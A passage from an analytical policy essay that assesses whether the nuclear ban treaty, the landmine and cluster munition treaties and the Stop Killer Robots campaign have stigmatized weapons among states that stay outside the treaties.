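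Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who led the Vienna conference, has answered some of these objections in writings that Williams quotes. He accepts that the treaty cannot eliminate a single weapon while the nuclear-armed states stay out, and calls it one of many necessary steps. He argues that it provides a legal basis for elimination, as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons did, and creates pressure for reductions. He also says it offers states a way to give up their weapons "once countries possessing these weapons are ready". He thinks the greater pressure on democracies results naturally from their open debates.

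This is a reasonable defense of having a treaty, but it gives stigma a smaller role than the original theory did. If governments have to be ready before they disarm, something has to make them ready, and Kmentt thinks the treaty can help. Williams complains that the treaty's supporters have not explained how it would interact with the other causes of disarmament. She seems right, and Kmentt's position is closer to the step-by-step approach than either side usually admits.

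Müller and Wunderlich also stand somewhere between the two camps. They identify four norms in the existing nuclear order: not using nuclear weapons, showing enough political restraint to prevent escalation, not spreading the weapons, and disarming. They argue that the ban treaty strengthens three of these but leaves out political restraint, which includes managing crises and keeping the balance of forces stable. Supporters of the step-by-step approach see progress on political restraint as a condition for disarmament. Müller and Wunderlich reply that the nuclear-armed states that set this condition have done the most to make the world unsafe.

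Some of the treaty's defenders reject the charge that it weakens nuclear inspections, since members keep the obligations they already had. But they concede that its rules could not police a world without nuclear weapons, where a few hidden bombs would matter enormously. The negotiators lacked the expertise to write such rules, because most of it belongs to the states that were absent. Kmentt summarizes the plan as "prohibition now, elimination and verification later". That order makes sense if the immediate aim is to stigmatize the weapons, but it gives a government worried about cheating little reason to join.

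### The view from Washington

Williams's main contribution is her interviews with American officials who dealt with the humanitarian conferences and the treaty under Barack Obama and in Donald Trump's first term. She argues that the treaty's supporters wrote most of the existing histories, and sets out to add the perspective of a nuclear-armed state.

She published the study with a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, although she states that the views are her own. Brad Roberts, who opposed the treaty, gave her his recollections and commented on her drafts. Her interviewees mostly described decisions that they or their colleagues had made, and they had an interest in making those decisions look reasonable.

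Kmentt writes that the nuclear-armed states boycotted the process. When asked, Williams's interviewees all rejected that word, partly because "nobody cared enough" to organize a boycott. They said they had been unsure what the first conference, in Oslo, was for. Before the second, in Mexico, the State Department offered to send an expert on responding to nuclear incidents, but the Mexican hosts published the agenda without settling the matter. The United States and Britain attended the third, in Vienna, after Austrian officials assured them that it was a fact-finding exercise, but Austria closed it with a pledge to pursue a prohibition. One White House official recalled asking a leader of the movement in 2015 what more the United States could do on disarmament and being told, "I'm not interested in the U.S. doing more."

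Williams concludes that the organizers deliberately excluded the nuclear-armed states, but some of her own evidence suggests that these states chose to stay out. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty issued a joint statement explaining why they would not attend Oslo. Internal British emails suggested that the government had planned to go but changed its mind for the sake of unity among the five. In October 2016 the United States wrote to its NATO allies, strongly encouraging them to vote against starting negotiations.

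The two accounts can be reconciled, despite the argument over the word "boycott", because each side's lack of interest in negotiating with the other encouraged the other's. Müller and Wunderlich, who call the absence an embargo, say that it strengthened those in the movement who wanted to proceed alone, and that after 2015 supporters preferred to negotiate without the nuclear-armed states and so avoid the compromises that might have attracted those states.

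If the officials' account is accurate, it weakens the theory of stigma. The officials say the issue rarely reached senior people, whereas a government that felt accused might have defended itself angrily.

### What would have happened without the treaty

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, whom Williams quotes, called the treaty a "missed opening" to reduce nuclear risks. Williams thinks the conferences could have continued as a "big tent" in which nuclear-armed and other states discussed the weapons' effects together. She also argues that the treaty distracted governments that could have pressed Russia to negotiate.

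The second claim is hard to believe. In 2013, four years before the treaty existed, Obama proposed cutting deployed strategic weapons by up to a third and sought matching cuts from Russia, which did not respond in kind. Müller and Wunderlich blame the lack of progress on Putin's government and on a Republican Congress that disliked arms control. Pressure from a few more non-nuclear states would probably not have swayed either of them. More general discussion might have been worthwhile, but the ban is unlikely to have prevented any actual disarmament.

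Supporters face a similar difficulty when they credit the treaty with changing how governments talk about nuclear weapons. In 2012, sixteen countries signed a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and by 2015, 159 supported such a statement. This shift happened before negotiations on a ban had begun, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though it may have sustained the humanitarian view since then.

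The war in Ukraine and China's build-up would have made nuclear weapons more attractive to many governments even without the treaty. Larger arsenals therefore do not show that the treaty backfired. The treaty may have exerted some pressure against expansion, but too little to stop it.

These years also do not settle which of the two theories is right. The step-by-step theory predicts no disarmament during war and rivalry, and the ban's supporters can say that stigma was still too weak to overcome the increased demand for nuclear protection. A calmer period like the 1990s would be a better test, but there has been none since the treaty was adopted. If stigma matters, governments in such a period should cut their arsenals further than they did after the Cold War and find it harder to stop at a few hundred weapons.

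### How long to wait

Defenders of the treaty can reply that norms often take decades to spread, but they could say the same after every disappointing year. The French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer has described the ban as a "forever-emerging" norm because it leaves out the main actors it is meant to constrain.

In 2021 Alicia Sanders-Zakre and Beatrice Fihn, two of ICAN's leading figures, made the theory easier to test by predicting roughly what would happen when. In the first few years, they expected members to begin carrying out their obligations and organizations in countries outside the treaty to start following the norm. Within the next decade, outside states, including nuclear-armed ones, would engage with the treaty and bring their weapons policies closer to it, but they would join only later.

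The first stage has partly happened. Members have agreed on how to start helping victims, and ABP, for example, has changed its behavior. The second stage should be visible by about 2031. The nuclear-armed states will not even observe the meetings, and several are moving their policies away from the treaty. If that is still true in the early 2030s, supporters will need a better explanation than that norms take effect slowly.

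The step-by-step approach has no comparable timetable. Its supporters can always say that the world is still too dangerous for disarmament, and Williams admits that they might rely on nuclear weapons forever. The complaint that a theory can never be proved wrong applies to them at least as much as to the ban's supporters.

Williams judges that the campaign has been "relatively successful" in carrying out its plan but has not achieved disarmament. She acknowledges that the treaty had been in force for only five years when she wrote.

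### How the four premises have fared

The idea that a treaty can stigmatize nuclear weapons has some support, but mostly in countries that already opposed them. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said in 2023 that nuclear arms were "the only possible response" to some of the threats his country faced, and leaders who believe that are unlikely to be ashamed of having them.

There is better evidence that the label can spread to institutions in allied countries. It reached a Dutch pension fund and the Dutch parliament, and hundreds of cities, including Berlin, Rome and Washington, have signed an ICAN appeal in support of the treaty. But cities do not control nuclear weapons, and national governments have so far put their alliances first.

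Among the holdouts, American officials worried about one thing, losing the cooperation of allies. They defined success as keeping those allies out of the negotiations and then out of the treaty. France and Russia favored speaking out against the treaty more loudly, and focused on its possible effect on customary international law. Like Roberts's worry about the nuclear umbrella, these concerns reflect practical and legal interests more than shame.

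Nothing since 2017 supports the last premise, that the harm from stigma can outweigh the value of the weapons. Sauer and Reveraert thought Britain was the holdout most likely to come under pressure. ICAN cites a 2017 poll in which 75 percent of the British public thought their government should join the negotiations. But in March 2021, less than two months after the treaty came into force, the government abandoned a plan to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads and raised the ceiling to 260.

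## Landmine and cluster munition bans and the states outside them

The nuclear campaign took its method from two earlier treaties, on antipersonnel landmines and on cluster munitions. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later, as mines do. The United States, Russia and China have never joined either treaty. But the United States followed most of the landmine treaty's rules for more than two decades, which is the best evidence so far that a ban can influence a major military power that rejects it.

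### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

Six organizations that had seen the effects of mines in the countries where they worked founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. By 1996 it had grown to 600 groups from over 40 countries (Horowitz and Macdonald, *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, 2017). Governments had tried to deal with mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but agreed on only modest new limits because every state had to consent. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within fourteen months and sign a complete ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, which came into force in March 1999. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their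 stocks and ten to clear their land.

Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions. It began in Oslo and also bypassed the CCW. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008.

Many members of these treaties had weapons to give up, unlike most members of the nuclear ban treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Forty-two members of the cluster munition treaty have destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.49 million weapons, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). The treaties clearly changed what their members did, but their effect on countries that haven't joined is harder to establish.

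### Production, trade and use outside the treaties

Most of the evidence comes from two annual reports, the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor. The campaigns themselves publish both reports, relying on public information because they have no right to inspect anything, so the reports may miss secret production or use. The figures below come from the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
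|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 |
| Non-members that produce the weapon or reserve the right to | 12 | 18 |
| Former producers that stopped without joining | Egypt, Israel, Nepal, United States | Argentina |
| Governments that recently used it | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine (a member) | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |

More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. Twelve states outside the treaty are still listed as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have not promised to refrain. The ban's success seems to extend beyond the treaty's members, although a country with a large stockpile gives up little by ending production.

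The cluster munition treaty has done less than the mine treaty to change production in countries that haven't joined. UN News (2025) reported that 18 countries had stopped making cluster munitions, and that all of them except Argentina had joined the treaty. Stigma may have persuaded some of them to join. But the United States gave up producing mines while refusing to join the mine treaty, and almost no government has done the same with cluster munitions.

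Votes at the United Nations suggest that many states outside the landmine treaty recognize the norm against mines. In General Assembly votes on resolutions about the treaty, 142 states voted in favor and 18 abstained in 1997, while 173 voted in favor, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against in 2024. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. Finnemore and Sikkink would count such excuses as evidence of a norm, but India and South Korea apparently still produce mines.

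Since 1997, at least 70 non-state armed groups have also promised to stop using mines, although others laid them in ten of the treaty's member states in 2024 and 2025. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the Landmine Monitor first appeared in 1999.

Some manufacturers went further than their governments. Singapore's ST Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made landmines or cluster munitions, though Singapore still reserves the right to produce both. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing weak orders and the political difficulty of getting exports approved. Investors had already begun to avoid such companies. Belgium banned the financing of cluster munition producers in 2007, and Norway's state pension fund had excluded ST Engineering over landmines. This fits the theory that stigma spreads through people who have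 little at stake in the weapon.

But a new customer can reverse this kind of change. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions. In September 2025, Israel resumed production under a three-year contract with the Pentagon, which Human Rights Watch (2026) put at $210 million or more.

The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) nevertheless argues that stigma has influenced non-members, citing Israel and Cambodia, which both protested when they believed others had used cluster munitions against them. This is weak evidence, because governments object to most weapons used against them, and Israel signed its contract with the Pentagon the same month.

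### American landmine policy

The United States began restricting landmines before there was a treaty. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, and in 1994 President Bill Clinton called for their "eventual elimination". But Clinton did not sign the treaty, because his administration argued that American forces still needed mines in Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the United States used antipersonnel mines in only one incident after that, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones and gave more money than any other country to clear mines abroad.

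Official policy was less stable than this conduct. In 2014 Barack Obama gave up the use of antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea. Donald Trump lifted that restriction in January 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. Biden's policy promised that, outside Korea, the United States would not help or encourage anyone to do anything "prohibited by the Ottawa Convention". This defined American policy by a treaty the United States had refused to join for 25 years. In his second term Trump has loosened the policy again, which the Arms Control Association expects to complicate efforts against landmines around the world.

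### Bower's argument

In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty works as part of a wider social system, in which legal rules and informal expectations put pressure on governments whether or not they have joined it. He chose landmines as a hard case because realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and self-interest, would expect the strongest military powers to ignore a treaty they dislike.

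Bower's evidence is that non-members have not ignored the mine ban. Several partly adopted the norm and said they would eventually support a complete ban, which E-International Relations' *Review* of his book describes as a notable shift. The United States is one of his main examples, and he returned to it in the 2020 article *Entrapping Gulliver*. He also warns that some non-members prefer other legal arrangements that would limit when mines can be used without banning them. India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, for example, all belong to a CCW protocol that restricts mines.

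The American record supports Bower up to a point. A government that did not care about the norm would have had little reason to keep revising its policy on a weapon it had almost stopped using, or to borrow the treaty's definition of what was wrong. But the treaty cannot have caused the export ban, which came five years earlier, though it may have helped keep the ban in place. The exception for Korea is a bigger problem for the argument, because the United States followed the treaty where mines were of little use to it but kept its freedom to use them in the one place where it thought they mattered.

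### Weapons for Ukraine

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine made landmines and cluster munitions more attractive to countries that had been content to do without them. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. Neither country belongs to the cluster munition treaty.

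Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty, which forbids members to acquire mines. The Biden administration nevertheless announced on November 20, 2024, that it would send Ukraine mines, and on December 2 it announced that it would send more. The transfers contradicted the policy Biden had adopted two years earlier and were the first US mine exports in 32 years. The administration did not disclose the number or type of mines.

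The American retreat on cluster munitions has continued under Trump. The State Department told Congress in August 2026 about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International (2026). Türkiye has also disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. The Cluster Munition Monitor found signs that the United States intends to resume producing them.

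In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the landmine treaty until the end of the war. It argued that the invasion broke Russia's 1994 promise not to use force against it and was therefore a fundamental change of circumstances, which can sometimes release a state from a treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", and that international law does not allow this argument during an armed conflict. The campaign seems to have the better legal case, since a ban on a weapon of war is of little use if states can suspend it when they are at war. Still, Ukraine offered a legal excuse instead of defending the use of mines, much as Austria's leaders in 2000 claimed to respect the standards they were accused of breaking.

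### The withdrawals

On March 6, 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty, saying this would strengthen its defenses against Russia. Forty-seven countries condemned the withdrawal. On March 18, the defense ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty too. They said that the security situation in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice".

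Finland followed in April. Its prime minister said that the country faced no immediate military threat, but that leaving would give it more ways to prepare for changes. All five states gave formal notice that summer. The withdrawals took effect for the three Baltic states on December 27, 2025, for Finland on January 10, 2026, and for Poland on February 20.

Some of their own military commanders had recently said they did not need mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons could achieve the same or greater effect. He added that mines did not work well against mechanized infantry and that guarding minefields around the clock would take a lot of people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to leave the treaty, three months before his defense minister recommended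 it. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider mines a critical capability.

The campaign against landmines collected these statements and had an incentive to choose ones that suited it, and a commander who sees no need for mines "currently" may change his mind. Even so, the statements make the withdrawals stronger evidence against the theory of stigma. If these countries had needed mines to survive, their withdrawal would show only that stigma has limits. On this evidence, the countries left mainly to have the option of using a weapon that some of their own generals considered second-rate, and a strong stigma should have prevented that.

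The five had previously been firm supporters of the ban. They had voted for the annual UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. As late as October 2024, Finland and the other Nordic countries urged every state to join it.

At least 22 members of the treaty, including seven NATO allies, expressed concern about the withdrawals. So did the UN Secretary-General, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and the African Group at the treaty's meetings, and campaigners presented a petition with more than 80,000 signatures. The Landmine Monitor called the public reaction from other members "relatively muted". None of the five states reversed its decision to withdraw, and all of them remained in NATO and the European Union. They were criticized but hardly stigmatized by Link and Phelan's definition, which requires a loss of status or discrimination.

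Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said that they will produce mines. None of the five states that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty is on the Landmine Monitor's 2026 list of governments that recently used mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined the treaty since the start of 2025. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 10 percent more than the year before, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The withdrawals cannot explain that increase, because they had barely begun to take effect and the highest numbers were in Myanmar and Syria.

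### When the stigma worked

Horowitz and Macdonald argue that autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than landmines, and they support this by giving several reasons why the landmine campaign succeeded. Those reasons also help to explain the behavior of states outside the landmine treaty.

The most important factor was probably that mines had little military value by the 1990s. Armies had once relied on them to protect borders and slow troops, but newer technology could do both jobs better, so the major powers did not fight very hard to keep them. The main exception was Korea, where the United States insisted on keeping mines.

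The victims were also easy to see. Campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs and publish weekly casualty figures, and Princess Diana drew the international press to partly cleared minefields in Angola and Bosnia. The harm also supported a legal argument, because mines injure soldiers and civilians alike, and the laws of war already required armies to distinguish between them.

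Everyone knew roughly what a landmine was. Horowitz and Macdonald note that governments agreed on a ban first and worked out the definition later.

Cluster munitions have visible victims and are fairly easy to define, but armies value them more highly than mines. Their stigma has also been weaker among non-members, as we would expect if low military value matters as much as it seems to. More non-members still make cluster munitions, or reserve the right to, than do so for mines, and the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine sixteen months before it sent mines. Two treaties are too few to prove that military value explains the difference, and the United States may have sent cluster munitions first just because Ukraine needed artillery ammunition more urgently.

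The war in Ukraine led several governments to think that they might need landmines, although mines still injured mostly civilians and the definition of a mine had not changed. The stigma against mines did not hold among the countries that felt most threatened, even though they had belonged to the mine ban treaty for years. It held better elsewhere. Norway, a NATO member that borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and criticized the countries that left. Norway had also led the campaign against cluster munitions, so leaving would have damaged its reputation more than Poland's or Latvia's. Human Rights Watch (2026) found no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member of the cluster munition treaty since governments adopted it in 2008.

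Nuclear weapons are easy to define, and the survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the nuclear tests have been among the ban's best advocates. But the governments that own these weapons believe nothing else can replace them. The landmine treaty influenced non-members most when they could follow it with almost no loss of military capability, and the nuclear-armed states do not think they could do the same with the nuclear ban.

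## What Stop Killer Robots took from the nuclear campaign

Human Rights Watch and six other organizations founded what is now Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, almost five years before governments adopted the nuclear ban treaty. The campaign resembles ICAN in many ways, mainly because both adopted the methods of the campaign against landmines. Stop Killer Robots gained experienced staff from the nuclear campaign itself, and another example of how governments can negotiate a treaty through the UN General Assembly when other talks are deadlocked. It first demanded a complete ban, as ICAN does, but now seeks a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

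### Origins in the landmine campaign

Human Rights Watch coordinated Stop Killer Robots until 2021. According to the campaign's *About Us*, Human Rights Watch also chairs the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions and helped bring about the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that Human Rights Watch does not work on nuclear disarmament. At least three other groups on the campaign's steering committee have also worked on landmines or cluster munitions.

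The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London in April 2013, a month after the Oslo conference on the effects of nuclear weapons. Mines Action Canada's launch statement, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The ban on blinding lasers was a closer precedent for this demand than anything in the nuclear campaign, which wanted to abolish weapons that states had owned for decades.

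Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* appeared in January 2017, two months before the nuclear negotiations opened. It describes ICAN, Stop Killer Robots and a campaign against the bombing of towns as parallel efforts that all followed the example of the landmine campaign and its partnership with small and medium-sized governments. Human Rights Watch helped lead the landmine campaign, so it might exaggerate that campaign's influence, but the dates support this account.

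### References to ICAN

After 2017 Stop Killer Robots could cite the nuclear ban treaty as a precedent, but its publications seldom mention ICAN. The clearest reference to the treaty is in its *Campaigner's Kit*, a 2019 handbook updated in February 2020. The handbook notes that governments went outside the CCW to ban landmines and cluster munitions. It presents the nuclear ban as a similar case, in which other countries turned to the General Assembly because the nuclear-armed states could not agree to disarm. It mentions ICAN by name mostly for its publicity, including cookies shaped like nuclear bombs.

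Other references to ICAN are incidental. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) names ICAN as an earlier winner of a peace award that Stop Killer Robots had just received, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists ICAN among the disarmament campaigns based in Geneva. The campaign's April 2025 policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, ends with a postal address "c/o ICAN". The two organizations are clearly close, but a shared address is weak evidence of what either learned from the other.

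Human Rights Watch (2017) was more explicit, saying that ICAN's Nobel Peace Prize recognized the humanitarian approach as the most effective way to deal with nuclear weapons "and other key disarmament issues".

### Coalition, staff and member groups

Both campaigns are coalitions in which a small central office coordinates the work and member groups lobby their own governments, a structure the landmine campaign began using in 1992. Stop Killer Robots had 301 member organizations in 76 countries at the end of 2025. ICAN had 731 partners in 113 countries, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Between June 2024 and March 2025, Stop Killer Robots also gave members about $232,000 in small grants for their work.

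The strongest evidence that Stop Killer Robots borrowed directly from ICAN is that people moved between the two campaigns. Clare Conboy, now head of campaigns and partnerships at Stop Killer Robots, served on ICAN's steering group and helped run its photo, video and social media teams during the treaty negotiations, then joined Stop Killer Robots in 2018. Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy since August 2025, pressed negotiators to include help for victims and environmental clean-up in the nuclear treaty. She was then at the British group Article 36, which sat on ICAN's steering group and also helps to govern Stop Killer Robots.

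Some of what these people brought with them was older than the nuclear treaty. For instance, Stop Killer Robots has funded a policy brief on helping victims of autonomous weapons, but the Harvard Law School clinic credits the cluster munition treaty with shaping how later agreements deal with victims.

Stop Killer Robots also has allies that earlier disarmament campaigns lacked. Its handbook calls the campaign "unique among disarmament campaigns" because companies working on AI and robotics are natural partners. In 2018 more than 160 AI-related companies and 2,400 individuals pledged not to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

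### The humanitarian argument

ICAN could draw on the testimony of Hiroshima survivors, but Stop Killer Robots began with no victims to speak for it. As late as January 2017, Human Rights Watch wrote that most people acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

The campaign therefore argued from principle and from the harm it expected. Human Rights Watch predicted that the weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from soldiers and could not judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm for its military purpose. It also thought that commanders, programmers and manufacturers would usually escape punishment for unlawful killings. Stop Killer Robots adds that a machine that targets people reduces them to data points, which it calls digital dehumanization. Unlike the first argument, this last one would still apply if the weapons became very accurate.

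In 2025 Stop Killer Robots extended its work to AI systems that help soldiers choose targets. The Harvard Law School clinic reports that Israel's use of such systems in Gaza has caused civilian casualties. The campaign can now point to people who have been harmed, though the treaty it is seeking would mostly not cover the systems that harmed them.

### Governments and parliaments

Like the landmine campaign and ICAN, Stop Killer Robots depends on small and middle-sized states. In its handbook, the campaign tells members to help build a "core group" of governments to lead the way to negotiations. Austria has taken on much of that role. In April 2024 it hosted 144 states at a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna and published a summary committing its supporters to new international law. Forty states later endorsed the summary, much as governments had joined Austria's 2014 pledge on nuclear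 weapons. Alexander Kmentt, who led the 2014 effort, was director for disarmament at the Austrian foreign ministry in 2024 and spoke at a forum that Stop Killer Robots held alongside the conference.

The two campaigns do not have all the same supporters. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and rejects the nuclear ban, but Human Rights Watch describes it as the first state to call for a ban on killer robots and probably the keenest supporter of one. Governments evidently judge each weapon by their own interests, so a government that rejects one ban can still campaign for another.

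Stop Killer Robots initially hoped for a new CCW protocol, but after years of slow talks there it became more interested in the General Assembly. Human Rights Watch (2020), a chapter making the case for a treaty, cites the nuclear ban as one of two precedents for that route. The other is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, so the nuclear campaign did not invent the route. By November 2022, Human Rights Watch wanted negotiations outside the CCW, with decisions made by majority vote.

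Both campaigns also ask members of parliament to sign a "Parliamentary Pledge" to press their governments for a treaty. ICAN's had 2,128 signatures by the end of 2024, about half of them from sitting members, according to ICAN's *2024 Annual Report*. Stop Killer Robots' had 132 by March 2025.

Stop Killer Robots had its best-documented success in a parliament in Belgium. In late 2016 the peace group Pax Christi Flanders drafted a motion against killer robots, and the opposition Green Party introduced it. More than 90 Belgian AI experts signed an open letter in support, and campaigners posted live coverage of the debates to embarrass members who resisted. A poll the campaigners commissioned found that most voters of every party wanted a ban. Willem Staes of Pax Christi Flanders called the poll "a real game-changer". In July 2018 parliament adopted the governing parties' version of the motion,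 which asked the government to help start negotiations on a ban and to ensure that the Belgian army never used killer robots.

The motion was not binding, and it asked Belgium to give up weapons its army did not have. By contrast, Belgium hosts American nuclear weapons and has not joined the nuclear ban treaty. This kind of lobbying seems to work better when it does not threaten an alliance.

### The claim that stigma reaches outsiders

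In its January 2017 article, Human Rights Watch preferred a ban to regulation partly because a complete prohibition "creates greater stigma against the weapons". The campaign was therefore using this argument before the nuclear treaty existed.

In June 2020, Human Rights Watch wrote that past experience showed that the stigma from a treaty "could also influence states not party and non-state armed groups". It added that the "absolute nature" of prohibitions increases stigma. Stop Killer Robots (2020) also promised, in its list of questions and answers, that a treaty would influence states that did not join.

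Human Rights Watch did not say which experience it had in mind, but it was almost certainly not nuclear weapons, because the ban treaty did not come into force until seven months later. The landmine treaty's influence on armed groups and the United States fits better, but American forces had little use for mines outside Korea. The *Campaigner's Kit* lists the United States, China, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Britain as investing heavily in autonomous weapons, so these countries probably have a much stronger incentive to keep them than the United States had to keep mines.

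### From a ban to a mixed treaty

In November 2019 Stop Killer Robots adopted *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), which the Harvard clinic had drafted. It proposes a treaty with three parts. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would prohibit weapons that can never be under such control, for example because they rely on machine learning too complex for people to understand. For all other weapons that select and attack targets, states would follow rules to maintain that control, such as limits on how long and over what area the weapons operate.

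The change took time to appear in the campaign's public language. Three months later, its handbook still said that the goal of a pre-emptive ban "has not changed since its inception". By November 2021, its guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots*, called for "limits on autonomy in weapon systems". The campaign now describes its aim as a treaty to "prohibit and regulate".

One reason for the change is that autonomy is hard to treat as a type of weapon. The campaign explained in a 2025 brief that autonomous weapons are not a class like landmines, because any system could count as one if its users set it to find and attack targets by itself. The ban it originally proposed covered only "fully autonomous" weapons. In 2017 Human Rights Watch classed Israel's Iron Dome and the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper, which shoot down incoming missiles or rockets, as automatic rather than autonomous. The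 2019 proposal covers any weapon that selects and engages targets with sensors, which is broad enough to include such defenses. Banning everything in that category would have outlawed systems that many governments consider essential and that the campaign had never opposed.

The new position is therefore less of a retreat than it appears. It keeps a prohibition on the weapons that worried the founders and adds rules for others that the old demand did not cover. It is also stricter on weapons that target people. In its 2020 proposal, the campaign wrote that the prohibitions "could extend" to weapons that identify people by data such as weight, heat or sound. By 2025 it wanted to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people.

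Diplomacy probably mattered too. In early 2020 only 30 states had called for a ban, although most participants in the Geneva talks were open to a treaty prohibiting or regulating the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that governments at a meeting in 2020 were converging on a combination of prohibitions and regulations, echoing the campaign's proposal. By 2025 more than 120 states supported a treaty. Supporting a treaty is much less demanding than supporting a ban, so the two figures do not show that the new demand won over 90 governments.

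Stop Killer Robots' *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* presents the group's model for autonomous weapons, which prohibits some configurations and sets requirements for the rest. A major military power could therefore join the treaty the group wants and keep its missile defenses. ICAN never made a similar compromise over its unconditional prohibition, and no nuclear-armed state can join the nuclear ban and keep its arsenal permanently. The organization Article 36 helped to shape both approaches.

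This flexibility has a drawback by the campaign's own reasoning. In 2017 Human Rights Watch warned that "mere regulation" would let governments obtain the weapons and tempt them into illegal use. In 2020 it acknowledged that some permitted systems could be used without meaningful human control. The stigma must also attach to a way of using force rather than to an object that people can recognize in a photograph. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said a treaty would work by "stigmatizing the removal of human control" (Common Dreams, 2022).

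### The 2026 campaigners' guide

Docherty was also lead author on the Harvard clinic's guide, published in May 2026. She and a student interviewed fourteen campaigners, including three from Stop Killer Robots and two from ICAN, about how to work in a more hostile climate. They interviewed no government officials, so the guide is better evidence of what campaigners believe than of what works.

The campaigners described other setbacks besides the withdrawals from the landmine treaty. Governments increasingly used national security to justify ignoring humanitarian rules. Funding for humanitarian groups worldwide fell by more than 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, and stricter American visa rules made it harder to attend UN meetings in New York.

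The Harvard Law School clinic advises campaigns to share communications or finance staff and split travel costs. It also advises them to spend less effort on diplomats and more on politicians and the public at home, where governments make their decisions. Alma Taslidžan of the aid group Humanity & Inclusion said campaigners should "speak less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC". The clinic recommends some of ICAN's methods for this, such as tracking which politicians and cities support a ban, and publishing reports on companies and universities that help make nuclear weapons. ICAN's reports have inspired local protests.

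This seems sensible, especially since the Belgian motion came from work of that kind. The clinic's advice to tell governments that a ban keeps a weapon "out of an enemy's arsenal" is less convincing, because a ban does so only if the enemy joins or feels the stigma. The landmine treaty never kept mines out of Russia's arsenal. The advice also fits poorly with the 2025 brief from Stop Killer Robots, which argued that countries would agree more easily if they focused on people rather than national security.

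The clinic also tells campaigners to blame setbacks on particular governments or on voting rules, so that the public does not conclude that the norms have failed. Russia has used the consensus rule in Geneva to block progress, but a campaign that explains every setback that way will find it hard to notice when a norm is weakening.

Isabelle Jones of Stop Killer Robots told the clinic that states still know it is in their interest "to be perceived as preventing human suffering". The five governments that left the landmine treaty probably want that reputation too, but they accepted some damage to it in return for the option of using mines.

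## Whether autonomous weapons can be stigmatized as a category

Autonomous weapons are hard to stigmatize as a class because, unlike landmines, which most people can recognize in a photograph, they may look exactly like weapons that a person steers. The difference is in their software. This difficulty is one reason Stop Killer Robots no longer asks for a complete ban. Stigma might still attach to something narrower, such as letting a machine choose which people to kill.

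### Warheads, landmines and autonomous weapons

| | Nuclear warhead | Antipersonnel landmine | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A bomb that works by nuclear fission or fusion | A device that explodes when a person steps on it or comes close | Any weapon, while it selects and attacks targets by itself |
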